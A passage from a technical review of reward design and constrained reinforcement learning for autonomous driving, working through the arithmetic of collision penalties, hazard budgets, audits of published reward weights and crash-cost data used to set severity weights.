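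The order of priorities can also be hard to defend. Censi and colleagues fed their planner false detections of two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while the car was moving at 9.5 metres per second, too fast to stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the oncoming lane, because the longer path gave it more distance in which to slow down. When avoiding collisions that were the car's fault took priority over avoiding those that others caused, it stayed in its lane, where the impact would be faster. Applied strictly, this order favours a violent crash that is someone else's fault over a slight one that is the car's fault. Censi and colleagues think that priorities involving safety and liability should come from regulation after public debate, not from engineers.

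Some rankings also depend on the situation. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo car that swerved almost into oncoming traffic to avoid a fallen scooter rider, and a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. The Waymo's swerve fits any reasonable ranking, but the Tesla's move puts comfort above staying on the correct side of the road, which few designers would want as a general rule.

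Rulebooks can still include weights. Censi and colleagues estimate that fully covering the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups. Rules with equal priority still need to be combined, and a weighted sum is one permitted way to do it. In a test with a lane change near an intersection, they added the penalty for changing lanes too late to a constant times the penalty for turning sharply, and the constant affected which path the car took.

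### A limit on total cost

In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises r − λc, and the standard algorithm adjusts the Lagrange multiplier λ to bring the expected total cost down to the limit d:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

Here J_c is the current policy's expected cost and η is a step size. With d = 1, η = 0.1 and λ = 2, an expected cost of 3 raises λ to 2.2, and the next policy gives more weight to safety. An expected cost of 0.5 lowers λ to 1.95.

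The adjustment can overshoot because the policy takes time to respond. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces this standard update with a controller that also responds to how long the cost has been too high and how fast it is rising. In simulated tests with ten random seeds, agents trained with the controller always reached the goal, compared with 90% of the time for the standard update, a difference that could come from a single seed. Neither version collided, but training was steadier with the controller.

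Training adjusts the multiplier λ, which sets how heavily the total cost counts against reward, but does not change the relative weights of the hazards within that total. If the designer gives a collision a weight of 10 and a minor hazard a weight of 1, they subtract 20 and 2 from the reward when λ = 2, and 50 and 5 when λ = 5. In both cases, one collision counts as much as ten minor hazards.

The limit turns this ratio into a budget. If d = 1 and there is no discounting, the agent must satisfy

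10 × (collisions per trip) + (minor hazards per trip) ≤ 1

The agent can use up its hazard budget with one minor hazard per trip, one collision in ten trips, or one collision in twenty trips plus a minor hazard on every other trip. It will choose whichever mix earns the most reward. Suppose that forcing its way into small gaps gains 5 points per trip and causes a collision on every tenth trip, while cutting corners gains 3 points and causes one minor hazard per trip. Both habits use up the budget, so the agent forces its way into gaps because that earns more, and it satisfies the constraint while crashing on 10% of its trips.

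*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) uses the same cost of 10 for a collision, leaving the road and driving into the opposite direction, with a limit of 0.01. Only the ratio of cost to limit matters here, so a cost of 1 and a limit of 0.001 would define the same constraint. Leaving discounting aside, that constraint allows one such event in 1,000 trips.

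Their best agent far exceeded this limit in simulation. In 2,000 test runs of an overtaking scenario, it had 99 collisions and left the road four times, roughly fifty times the permitted rate. At an intersection it had 14 such events, seven times the permitted rate. Li and colleagues chose a limit near zero so that the agent would keep reducing its cost throughout training. Under the standard update, an unreachable limit keeps λ rising, which gradually makes the agent prioritize cost over reward, much like a lexicographic order.

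The limit also doesn't specify how the agent should avoid hazards. In Li and colleagues' overtaking tests, another algorithm had almost the same number of collisions (97) as their own agent, but it ran out of time in 887 of the 2,000 runs, while theirs never did. Running out of time carries no safety cost, so the two agents are nearly equal under the constraint. Li and colleagues trained each algorithm only once on these scenarios, so the exact numbers may be partly due to chance.

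### One limit per hazard

Separate limits stop the agent from spending its allowance for minor hazards on collisions. The designer might allow 0.001 collisions and 1 minor hazard per trip, with a multiplier for each. The agent then maximises

r − λ₁c₁ − λ₂c₂

and has to keep collisions below one in a thousand trips, however few lines it crosses. The weights of 10 and 1 no longer affect what is allowed, because multiplying a cost and its limit by the same number leaves the constraint unchanged. The algorithm learns the exchange rate between the two hazards as the ratio of λ₁ to λ₂.

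The designer still has to choose the limits, and each limit permits some level of hazard. Once the agent is below the collision limit, λ₁ falls towards zero, and so does the incentive to drive more safely. A low limit is also hard to check. An agent that averages exactly one crash per thousand trips has a 37% chance of completing a given thousand without a crash, so changes in λ₁ will often be due to chance.

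If the agent can't meet both limits, for instance because the only safe way through a street of parked cars is to cross the line repeatedly, both multipliers keep rising at rates that depend on how far the agent exceeds each limit. Suppose it averages 0.011 collisions and 2 minor hazards per trip, exceeding the limits by 0.01 and 1. With equal step sizes, the multiplier for minor hazards grows a hundred times faster, and the agent learns to avoid crossing the line even when that makes collisions more likely.

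If the designer first divides each cost by its limit, the relative excesses become 10 for collisions and 1 for minor hazards. A collision also then has a cost of 1,000 instead of 1, so its penalty grows 10,000 times faster than the penalty for a minor hazard. This change of units reverses the priority of the two hazards. If the limits might conflict, it is better to state which one takes priority, as a lexicographic method does.

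### Binary and graded costs

The costs so far have been binary, recording only whether an event happened, so a limit on them is easy to interpret as a frequency. But these events are rare during training, which makes their costs hard to predict. In simulated robot navigation tasks with sparse costs, Li and colleagues found that agents underestimated future costs early in training and exceeded their limits. They consider this underestimation the main obstacle in such tasks, ahead of how the agent explores.

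Like a constant penalty, a binary cost gives the agent little reason to limit the damage once the event has happened or become unavoidable. Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a 45 km/h speed limit. If the violation score is 1 for any speeding, a car that has to speed briefly has no reason to slow down again. They suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, possibly multiplied by the greatest excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that a car that can't avoid the collision still brakes.

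Jiang and colleagues use a graded cost that starts before contact. They first define a function that combines how close the car is to overlapping an obstacle with how close it is to skidding out of control. From more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres by professional drivers, a network then learns to estimate V, the worst value this function will reach if the car responds as well as it can. This is a form of reachability analysis, which asks whether a system can still avoid a bad state. The cost is

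c = V/ε, clipped to lie between 0 and 1

The cost is zero while the car can still stay safe, rises as the predicted violation gets worse, and stays at 1 once V reaches the constant ε, so worse violations beyond that point get the same cost.

Jiang and colleagues argue that a binary cost would lose information about severity, but they did not train an agent with one. They instead compared agents whose cost used the prediction V with agents whose cost used the present value of the same function. In simulation, with an obstacle 40 metres ahead on a slippery road, both kinds of agent avoided every collision. Agents with the predictive cost always recovered and reached the goal, while the others did so in 70% of runs. Because both costs were graded, this result supports looking ahead but doesn't show whether grading helps. The researchers also used the trained policy to drive a production car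 on a low-grip test surface at about 15 metres per second, where it swerved more smoothly than a conventional planner and controller. The two systems differed in more than the cost, so the test doesn't isolate the cost's effect.

Grading the cost makes the budget harder to interpret. The limit in this experiment was 1.0, which, before discounting, allows one time step at the maximum cost or ten steps at 0.1. It is not obvious how to convert that into crashes per trip. The designer also still has to weigh hazards against each other, because the scaling of the two safety measures determines how much overlap counts the same as a given amount of instability. The reward also contains fixed penalties for collisions, leaving the road and turning too far off course.

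The method used to combine graded violations over a drive can change which drive ranks higher. Chang and colleagues score clearance by the single worst violation, but also consider adding the violations up. Suppose one car passes a single vehicle 0.5 metres too close, while another passes four vehicles, each 0.2 metres too close. The second car ranks higher by the worst violation (0.2 against 0.5) but lower by the sum (0.8 against 0.5).

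Liu and colleagues add graded and binary costs together and set one limit on the total. Their highway agent's cost is a continuous measure of risk from nearby vehicles and road edges, plus 5 for a lane violation and 5 for a collision. A collision therefore adds the same as a lane violation, apart from any difference in the risk measure. In light traffic, their system had no collisions in 100 simulated trials, but routine risk still brought its average cost to 8.2 per episode, more than the 5 points added for a collision.

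The results in dense traffic show how little this total reveals about collisions:

| System | Episodes with a collision | Average cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' full system | 8.4% | 17.8 |
| CVPO, a constrained learning algorithm | 44.2% | 18.5 |
| SafeDreamer, a constrained planner with a learned model of traffic | 21.5% | 21.6 |
| SAC-Lag, which uses a Lagrange multiplier | 37.6% | 25.4 |

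CVPO crashed five times as often as the full system, though their costs were almost the same. It also crashed twice as often as SafeDreamer, despite having a lower cost. If each crash adds 5 once, collisions account for only about 2.2 of CVPO's total cost of 18.5. Crashes may also lower the total by ending an episode before more risk accumulates. The averages vary enough between runs that small differences in cost mean little, but the differences in collisions are large. Limiting the total cost therefore could not reliably keep collisions rare. Liu and colleagues did not test the cost terms separately, so it is unknown whether their agent would have done better with the risk measure as a training signal and a separate limit on collisions.

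## The weights in published reward functions, and what they imply

Most published driving agents learn from a sum of rewards and penalties whose constants the researchers chose by hand. Anyone can check these constants with simple arithmetic before training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) does this for 19 publications, mostly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and examines ten of them closely. The publications date from 2017 to 2020, so the audit doesn't describe current practice, but its tests work on any reward function.

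Only one of the ten papers fully described its rewards, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode. Without those details, a reader can't tell how large a penalty really is. Knox and colleagues got the missing details for the other nine papers by writing to their authors.

### A crash against a parked car

The simplest test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking place. Knox and colleagues assume that everyone affected would prefer the parked car, so its return should be higher. They leave out discounting, which they regard as an aid to training rather than part of the task. They also assume that the car collects no avoidable penalties before the crash.

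The calculation was possible for nine of the ten papers. The tenth has no collision penalty and its episodes never end. In seven of the nine, the crash had the higher return.

The reward function published with the CARLA simulator in 2017 is an extreme case of a low collision penalty. It adds 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage, which runs from 0 to 1. On a 1-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway receives about 500, while a car that stays parked receives 0. The crash subtracts at most 0.00002, which equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress.

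Another function from the audit subtracts 10 for a collision, but at 5 metres per second the car earns a reward of 4.9 every tenth of a second, so about 0.2 seconds of driving offsets the penalty.

In both cases the problem comes as much from the reward for driving as from the penalty. Rewards for each metre or second add up before the crash, whereas a car that crashed would never receive a bonus for arriving. Knox and colleagues use two taxi services to illustrate another odd consequence of rewarding distance. One always drops its passengers halfway, and the other completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both earn the same average reward for progress, though few commuters would think them equally good.

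Penalties for waiting can have the same effect as rewards for moving. Abouelazm and colleagues, citing the audit, describe a car whose path is blocked by a stationary obstacle. If the agent is penalized for every moment it waits, the total eventually exceeds the collision penalty, and the agent scores higher by driving into the obstacle.

### How many successful trips offset one crash

A reward function can pass this test and still tolerate a great many crashes, since the test only compares parking with a certain crash. The audit's next test asks how often the car can crash before parking becomes the better choice. Suppose that a fraction p of trips succeeds and the rest end in a crash halfway. At the indifference point, driving and parking have the same expected return:

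G_parked = p · G_success + (1 − p) · G_crash

Rearranging this gives the number of successful trips per crash:

p/(1 − p) = (G_parked − G_crash) / (G_success − G_parked)

The numerator is what a crash loses compared with staying parked, and the denominator is what a success gains. Each crash also adds half a route to the distance driven, so

kilometres per crash = [p/(1 − p) + 0.5] × route length

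In the audit's worked example, a crash returns −10, parking −5 and a success 10. Parking is 5 better than a crash and 15 worse than a success, so driving and parking are equally good at one success for every three crashes. On a 1-kilometre route, that is one crash per 0.83 kilometres if crashes happen halfway along on average.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated a crash rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37, an estimate of the added risk at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 or more. None of the nine reward functions required a lower crash rate than that. For the seven that had failed the first test, no crash rate was high enough to make parking better than driving.

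The comparison is rough, as they acknowledge. Police never hear about many minor bumps that a simulator would record as collisions. Also, one of the nine functions was for a racing game, which they say shouldn't be held to the standards of real roads.

Of the two functions that passed the first test, the stricter came from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. Its reward function subtracts 1,000(v² + 0.5) for a collision, where v is the speed in metres per second. A successful 40-metre drive took 29.6 seconds and returned about −31, while a car that stayed parked until the time limit returned −120. Knox and colleagues give a crash a return of −516, which seems to be a mistake, because the collision penalty alone is about 2,330 at the average speed of 1.35 metres per second. With their figure, driving and staying parked have equal average returns at 4.5 successes per crash, or one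 crash every 0.2 kilometres. With the penalty calculated at the average speed, they are equal at about 25 successes per crash, or one crash every kilometre.

The factor-of-five correction barely affects the conclusion, because they estimate that this function would still favour driving at 2,000 times the drunk teenager's crash rate.

The other function, for crossing intersections, gave −10 for a collision, +1 for reaching the far side and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. Its indifference point depends heavily on the time limit. If a crossing takes ten seconds and the episode ends after 20, waiting throughout scores −1 and the indifference point is about six successes per crash. If the episode ends after 60 seconds, as it did in scenarios with blocked views, waiting scores −3 and the indifference point drops to about two. The longer limit therefore made the same collision penalty more lenient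 in the scenarios where the driver could see least.

### The objection that the car will not move

Matching human drivers' crash rate would take very large penalties. Suppose a successful 1-kilometre trip scores 1 more than staying parked, and the designer will accept one crash per 100,000 kilometres. A crash must then score about 100,000 less than staying parked.

The usual objection is that an agent with such a penalty would freeze before it had learned to drive, as Cornelisse and colleagues warned.

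Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can avoid this by starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or by adding reward shaping that stays separate from the true reward. They also argue that a low penalty is a poor solution, because whether a penalty discourages collisions without teaching the car to stay still depends on how well the agent currently drives. The most useful penalty for training therefore changes as the agent improves, but the definition of the task shouldn't change with it. They suggest fixing the true weight first and raising the training weight towards it.

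This is a good reason to keep the two weights apart, but it doesn't show that training would succeed. Knox and colleagues leave that to future work. Even an agent that starts out driving well would have to learn from rare and enormous penalties, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered too noisy to rely on.

### Constants chosen by trial and error

The audit also covered how researchers chose their weights. Eight author teams described their process, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote down a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched how it drove, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied.

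Collision penalties can be so low because designers adjust them according to how the car behaves. A designer who sees the car freeze will probably lower the penalty, and one who sees it crash will raise it. The final penalty is therefore whatever worked with one algorithm in one simulator, and it needn't have any relation to how bad a collision is.

Knox and colleagues list several ways in which choosing weights by trial and error can mislead. The weights may suit the tested situations and fail in others. Designers probably train their final agent for longer than the trial agents, so the weights may not suit the longer run. If a paper then compares several algorithms, the one used to tune the weights has an unfair advantage. Knox and colleagues do accept trial and error for reward shaping, which is only a training aid, and when watching the agent changes the designer's mind about what good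 driving is.

Few of the papers separated reward shaping, which is meant to guide learning, from rewards that measure the outcome. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping, for example by penalizing lane changes or any steering away from straight ahead. Eight of those 13 were among the ten papers they studied closely, and none of the eight stated which rewards were shaping. Shaping can work against safety, for example when a lane-change penalty applies to a car moving over to give an erratic driver more room.

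Abouelazm and colleagues found much the same in their review. They cite nine papers with hand-tuned weights and note that designers have no intuitive guidelines for setting them. They cite another 13 that add the terms without weights, and criticise this approach for giving safety the same weight as progress. That criticism goes too far, because the size of a term acts as its weight. LeTS-Drive, one of the 13, has a collision penalty of at least 500, compared with 0.1 for a time step. A plain sum makes the weights harder to see, though, since the reader has to work out how large each term can get.

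### Weights from 2025 and 2026

Three recent studies show that the same tests are still useful. *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Ou and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent in GPUDrive, a simulator that runs many scenes in parallel, and alters the simulated traffic to target the agent's current weaknesses. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) uses recorded traffic in another simulator, MetaDrive, to train an agent that takes account of the risk to everyone on the road. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz, 2025) trains one agent in CARLA that can switch between driving styles such as comfortable and aggressive. Its main safety penalties are the same for every style.

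| Study | Collision | Leaving the road | Reaching the goal | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | −3.5 | −0.75 per step | +0.5 | not listed |
| Li and Okhrin | −10 for a vehicle, −15 for a pedestrian or cyclist | −15, once | +25 | 0 |
| Surmann and colleagues | −5 before adjustments | −1.2 per step | +20 | −3.5 per step |

Comparing the entries requires some assumptions. Hu and colleagues keep other shaping rewards from GPUDrive but don't list them, so the calculations below leave those out. The calculations also set a parked car's return to zero.

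Li and Okhrin also reward speed. The car receives 0.7 per step at the desired speed and nothing at a standstill. A step lasts 0.1 seconds, and each step's reward is counted once. The calculations leave out a small reward for progress, which would only strengthen the result, and a penalty for jerky driving, which is zero at constant speed.

In the study by Surmann and colleagues, the penalty for a collision is 5 plus an amount that depends on the force of the impact. Collisions with the surroundings have a multiplier of 1.7 and are weighted more heavily than collisions with other vehicles. The calculations use a multiplier of 1 for vehicles, ignore the impact term, and add the penalty of 5 for ending the episode, so the total penalty for a gentle collision with a vehicle is 10. They also assume that a car that never sets off is penalized for idling at every step until the episode ends, after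 200 steps without progress.

With discounting left out, the results are:

| Reward function | Parked | Crash halfway | Success | Successes per crash at the indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 0 | −3.5 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Li and Okhrin, final rewards only | 0 | −10 | 25 | 0.4 |
| Li and Okhrin, with the speed reward on a 20-second trip | 0 | 60 | 165 | none |
| Surmann and colleagues | −705 | −10 or higher | higher still | none |

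The GPUDrive weights pass the crash-versus-parked test. They make driving worthwhile if the car completes more than seven trips for each crash, so crashing on just under one trip in eight is acceptable. On 1-kilometre routes, the indifference point is one crash per 7.5 kilometres.

Discounting makes these weights stricter. Hu and colleagues train with a discount factor of 0.99. If a crash comes at step 50 and the goal bonus at step 100, discounting shrinks the bonus more than the penalty, which raises the indifference point from 7 successes per crash to about 12.

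The final rewards in the ethics-aware study also pass the first test, but only because they leave out the rewards the car collects along the way. At the desired speed, the car collects 10.5 in speed reward over 15 steps, so 1.5 seconds of driving offsets the penalty for hitting another vehicle. Offsetting the penalty for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist takes 22 steps, or 2.2 seconds. Driving longer than that at the desired speed scores higher than parking, even if every trip ends in a crash.

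The style-switching agent has the opposite problem, because its penalty for standing still is so large. A car loses 10.5 points by idling for three steps, more than it loses in a gentle collision with a vehicle. A car that crashes immediately therefore scores almost 700 points more than one that stays parked. The comfortable style gives a stationary car up to 1.2 points per step, but its total is still −465.

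The formula might also mean that the idling penalty doesn't apply on a clear road. The parked car would then lose only 5. The car that crashes halfway would still score higher, because driving at the target speed earns up to 1.75 per step, enough to offset the collision penalty in six steps.

#### Which hazard costs more

The same numbers can be used to compare hazards. Under the GPUDrive weights, five steps off the road add up to a penalty of 3.75, which is more than the penalty for a collision. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, the agent reaches that total in half a second. Hu and colleagues explain that the larger collision penalty encourages the agent to put collision avoidance first, but this is true only when the agent leaves the road briefly.

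Suppose the car can avoid a crash only by swerving off the road for six steps, then returns and reaches the goal. The swerve scores −4 in total (−4.5 for the off-road steps and +0.5 for the goal), while the collision scores −3.5, so an agent that perfectly maximized this reward would choose to crash. The simulator removes a car when it collides, so a crash also prevents any further off-road penalties.

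In Li and Okhrin's setup, leaving the road ends the episode, so how long the car stays off the road doesn't matter. The penalty for leaving the road is 15, compared with 10 for hitting another vehicle, so a car that has to do one or the other scores 5 points more by hitting the vehicle. Hitting a pedestrian also carries a penalty of 15, so the final rewards don't favor leaving the road over hitting a pedestrian.

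A high penalty for leaving the road could be justified when the car is moving fast, because it might have hit something like a tree if the simulator hadn't stopped. But the same constant also applies when the car rolls gently onto grass, which hardly seems as bad as running someone over.

The weights from Surmann and colleagues have a similar ordering problem. Nine steps off the road bring a total penalty of 10.8, slightly more than a gentle collision with a vehicle, including the penalty for ending the episode. The penalty for a single step of idling is almost as large as for three steps off the road, so an agent stuck in a queue would be penalized less per step if it drove on the pavement. The reward function also gives a bonus of 2.75 for braking when an obstacle is ahead. If the bonus applies at every step, a car that brakes for four steps and then gently hits the obstacle receives 11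 in bonuses and 10 in penalties.

Some of these penalties also overlap, which is a warning sign according to the audit. A car drifting off its route can be penalized for its distance from the lane centre, its distance from the route, crossing into another lane and leaving the road.

#### The safety cost in the ethics-aware study

Judging Li and Okhrin's design by its reward alone is unfair, because their main agent also has a limit on a separate safety cost. That cost combines the probability of a collision with the harm it would do, so a car that earns a high reward before crashing could still exceed the limit.

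They also trained an agent on the reward alone, which gives some idea of what the safety cost contributes. In 75 recorded traffic scenes not used in training, the reward-only agent imposed an average risk of 0.398 on other road users, on the study's own scale. The main agent with the strictest cost limit imposed 0.071. When the researchers subtracted the cost from the reward as an ordinary penalty, the risk was 0.158.

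In four scenes examined in detail, the reward-only agent crashed in two and the main agent crashed in none. This fits the arithmetic, though four chosen scenes are weak evidence about crash rates. The agents with and without the constraint also differed in how they selected experiences to learn from, so the constraint may not account for the whole difference.

### From weights to behaviour

The crash-versus-parked test concerns whether the car should set off at all, so a reward function that fails it does not necessarily train a car to crash on purpose. Once driving, a car that crashes also loses the reward it would have earned on the rest of the trip. With CARLA's original weights, that loss is about 500 points halfway along a 1-kilometre route.

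This reward function is bad at discouraging risks late in a trip. Ten metres from the destination, a car that crashes loses only about 10 points of future progress. If a risky manoeuvre earned slightly more than a safe one, the collision penalty would do nothing to stop it. So the comparison with a drunk teenager describes how much risk would score better than parking under these weights, but it doesn't predict how the trained agent will drive.

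The same weights can also produce agents that drive quite differently, so the weights alone don't predict how often an agent will crash. Surmann and colleagues kept the reward function fixed while changing what the agent could see. Agents given images that labelled each object by type collided with vehicles at a rate of 0.40 on the paper's scale. Agents that were also given depth information had a rate of 1.02, although they hit fixed objects less often. Results varied a lot among the ten agents trained for each version, so the exact ratio means little.

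Hu and colleagues report that their agent avoided at-fault collisions in 96.7% of difficult test scenes, compared with 85.7% for ordinary training with the same rewards. These numbers are not good evidence about the effect of training until someone explains why three of the paper's baselines have the same results as other systems. The results for ordinary training match those listed for NavFormer, a system from a public leaderboard, to the decimal on all six measures. Two other baselines match two other leaderboard systems in the same way.

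A crash in testing may therefore mean that the weights made the crash worthwhile, or that the agent failed to learn what the weights rewarded. Many papers don't report enough to tell which. Of the eight closely studied papers with reward shaping, only three reported the returns of their trained agents. The other five used measures such as success rates, which don't show how well the agent did by its own reward function.

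Knox and colleagues suggest distinguishing the two causes by taking a recorded drive that contains the unwanted behaviour, changing as little as possible to remove it, and comparing the returns of the two versions. If the original scores higher, the reward function has a loophole. If the corrected version scores higher, the agent probably hasn't learned well enough, and changing the weights may not help.

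For example, suppose a car trained with the GPUDrive weights hits another vehicle when it could have swerved off the road. The crash scores −3.5. A swerve with two steps off the road would have scored −1.5 + 0.5 = −1, so crashing was a mistake under these weights. If the swerve had needed eight steps off the road, it would have scored −5.5, and crashing would have been the better choice.

This works well for a single incident, but somebody has to notice the behaviour and construct the alternative. Abouelazm and colleagues consider it impractical to search for loopholes by hand in a task as complex as driving. They suggest using programs that generate critical traffic situations as a first step towards automatic checks. These programs could find cases a designer would never think of, but someone would still have to decide which of the two drives was better.

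## Severity taken from crash data and expert judgement

Injury statistics, crash costs and expert opinion can all supply severity weights without a simulator or a learning algorithm. They give fairly good ratios between the weights for different crashes, from minor damage to a death, but are much less reliable for hazards that usually end without a crash.

### What a crash costs

American police usually grade each person in a crash with a letter: K for killed, A for an incapacitating injury, B for a lesser but evident injury, C for a possible injury, and O for property damage only. Medical researchers use a finer scale, MAIS, which grades a person's worst injury from 0 (none) through 1 (minor), 2 (moderate) and 3 (serious) up to 6 (untreatable). *Crash Cost Methodology 2025*, from the US truck and bus regulator, FMCSA, presents the two scales side by side and assigns costs to them. These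 costs include economic losses, such as medical care, lost work, legal fees, congestion and damaged property, and lost quality of life, measured in years of healthy life. The method comes from *The economic and societal impact of motor vehicle crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023), the crash-cost report of the US road safety agency, NHTSA.

Economists value preventing a death by what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $116 to lower their risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death. This sum is called the value of a statistical life, and Knox and colleagues give $11.6 million as the U.S. Department of Transportation's figure for 2020. The department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* provides for annual updates as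 prices and incomes change, so a designer should look up the current figure.

The National Safety Council's *Costs of Motor-Vehicle Injuries* lists average costs per person for 2024, including lost quality of life. The third column below shows these costs rescaled so that a crash without injury has a weight of 10. The last column shows the constant penalty of 10 that several published reward functions use for every collision with a vehicle.

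| Outcome for one person | Average cost | Weight from cost | Constant penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injury observed | $19,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Possible injury | $138,000 | 73 | 10 |
| Evident injury | $253,000 | 133 | 10 |
| Disabling injury | $1,167,000 | 614 | 10 |
| Death | $14,393,000 | 7,575 | 10 |

These costs are per person, so a designer has to add them up for everyone involved, and the first row is only the nearest match to a crash that causes only property damage. A constant penalty would make an agent choose a 50% chance of killing someone over a 60% chance of a scrape. If the penalties are weighted by these costs instead, the expected penalty for the first option is over 600 times that for the second.

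The ratios depend on what the costs include. KOZE's *NHTSA*, a local radio station's summary of the crash-cost report, gives the economic cost alone as $1.6 million for a death and $979,000 for a critically injured survivor. This makes a death only 1.6 times as bad as a critical injury, because the figures include medical bills but not the loss of life itself. The National Safety Council recommends using the broader costs, which include that loss, when weighing costs against benefits, as a reward function does.

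Deaths also make up less of the total harm than the weight of each death suggests. NHTSA's *Traffic Crashes Cost America $340 Billion in 2019* estimates that 36,500 people died and 4.5 million were injured that year. At $11.6 million each, the deaths come to $423 billion. Claims Journal (2023) puts the total cost, including lost quality of life, at $1.37 trillion, so deaths account for roughly 31% and penalising only fatal crashes would leave out most of the harm.

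### Putting the whole drive in money

Crash costs determine how crashes compare with each other, but the designer still has to weigh crashes against progress, time and comfort. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing all of these in one currency. The return would then be the change in expected net profit across everyone the drive affects, and the terms could be added without weights. They know of no driving agent trained this way.

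Suppose a completed 1-kilometre trip is worth $2 more than staying parked. A crash without injury cancels the gains of 9,500 trips, so if no crash ever hurt anyone, driving would be worth no more than staying parked at one crash per 9,500 trips. Under Hu and colleagues' weights, that point is one crash per seven trips. A death cancels the gains of about 7.2 million trips. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, saving a minute justifies an added risk of death of about 1 in 35 million, using the 2020 value of a statistical life.

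Such ratios again create the problem of rare, enormous penalties. The designer can reduce it by subtracting the average cost for each kind of crash instead of waiting for a simulated death. If one in 100 crashes at a certain speed is fatal, subtracting $143,930 for the risk of death at every crash at that speed has the same average effect as subtracting $14.4 million at each fatal one. The agent then learns something from every crash, though the crashes themselves remain just as rare.

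Breaking the law can lead to fines, hours lost to courts and police, and even prison, and Knox and colleagues see no obvious way to convert these into one unit. Fines also cancel out if the sum includes everyone's gains and losses, because the driver's payment goes to the treasury. Only the cost of enforcement and any harm the offence did would then remain.

Passengers' experience is also hard to quantify. A passenger may be frightened when the driver brakes late, even if the driver had already seen the hazard. Knox and colleagues distrust surveys as a measure of this and wonder whether it would be better to observe whether the passenger uses the service again. They also question whether the reward terms should be added together, because success might require several things at once, such as arriving without colliding.

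### Hazards that usually end without a crash

Nobody publishes a standard cost for an offside excursion. One way to derive it is to treat the hazard as a chance of a crash:

w = p₁W₁ + p₂W₂ + …

Here W₁, W₂ and so on are the costs of different crash outcomes, and each p is how much the hazard raises the probability of the corresponding outcome.

Take running a red light, with probabilities invented for illustration and one person affected per crash:

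| Outcome | Added probability | Cost | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injury | 1 in 100 | $19,000 | $190 |
| Evident injury | 1 in 500 | $253,000 | $506 |
| Disabling injury | 1 in 2,000 | $1,167,000 | $584 |
| Death | 1 in 20,000 | $14,393,000 | $720 |
| Total | | | $2,000 |

Running the light weighs about 1 on the scale where a crash without injury weighs 10. Death is the rarest outcome but contributes the most to the total, and its probability is the hardest to measure. If that probability were 1 in 5,000, the total would double to about $4,200.

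Real probabilities are hard to get. Crash records include the times someone ran a red light and crashed, but not the times they ran one safely, so someone has to count those separately. Human drivers who run lights may also be drunk, distracted or speeding, which causes part of the danger. A simulated agent that knows the position of every car would have a different crash rate. The probability also varies with the situation, so a constant averaged over all junctions is too high for an empty one at night and too low for a busy one at noon.

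The formula is still useful for checking existing weights. Irfan and colleagues penalise leaving the road 100 times as much as failing to yield to a pedestrian for one decision step. That ratio would be right if leaving the road added 100 times as much expected harm, which seems doubtful on a slow city street.

#### Counting the same crash twice

The $2,000 already includes the crashes that follow from running the light. If the simulator also produces those crashes and the agent is penalised for them at full cost, running the light costs $4,000 on average. Knox and colleagues warn about counting the costs of law-breaking again under collisions.

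If q is the probability of each outcome in the simulator, the penalty should cover only what the simulator leaves out:

w = (p₁ − q₁)W₁ + (p₂ − q₂)W₂ + …

If the simulator has no cross traffic, every q is zero and the full $2,000 applies. If it reproduces real crash rates, w is zero and only the crash penalty applies. Designers often stage dangerous encounters more frequently than they occur on roads, which can make q larger than p and w negative. A negative w would reward the agent for running red lights, so it is better to give the staged encounters less weight in training.

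A designer might want the early penalty anyway, since crashes are rare and a penalty at the red light lets the agent learn sooner what went wrong. For this kind of reward shaping, Knox and colleagues recommend methods that provably leave the best policies unchanged. A standard method would subtract $2,000 when the car enters on red and add it back when the car clears the junction or crashes. Without discounting, the early penalty cancels out, and only the crash penalty affects which policy is best.

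There is also a good case for penalising the violation in itself. It makes other drivers brake hard, frightens passengers and pedestrians, creates work for the police, and means people can no longer rely on a green light. Crash costs don't include these harms, so penalising them isn't double counting. The extra penalty also gives some protection against an agent that is wrongly confident the junction is clear. But the designer should write down what it covers, because otherwise it is hard to tell from a second penalty for the same crash.

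### Multiplying probability by harm

Instead of using a fixed penalty for each hazard, some recent agents estimate the risk at each moment as the probability of a collision times the harm it would do. Li and Okhrin calculate harm from the sudden change in a person's or vehicle's speed on impact. For road user A struck by B, this is

Δv = m_B/(m_A + m_B) × closing speed

where m is mass. Their harm score then runs from 0 to 1:

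H = 1/(1 + e^(4.457 − 0.177Δv − c))

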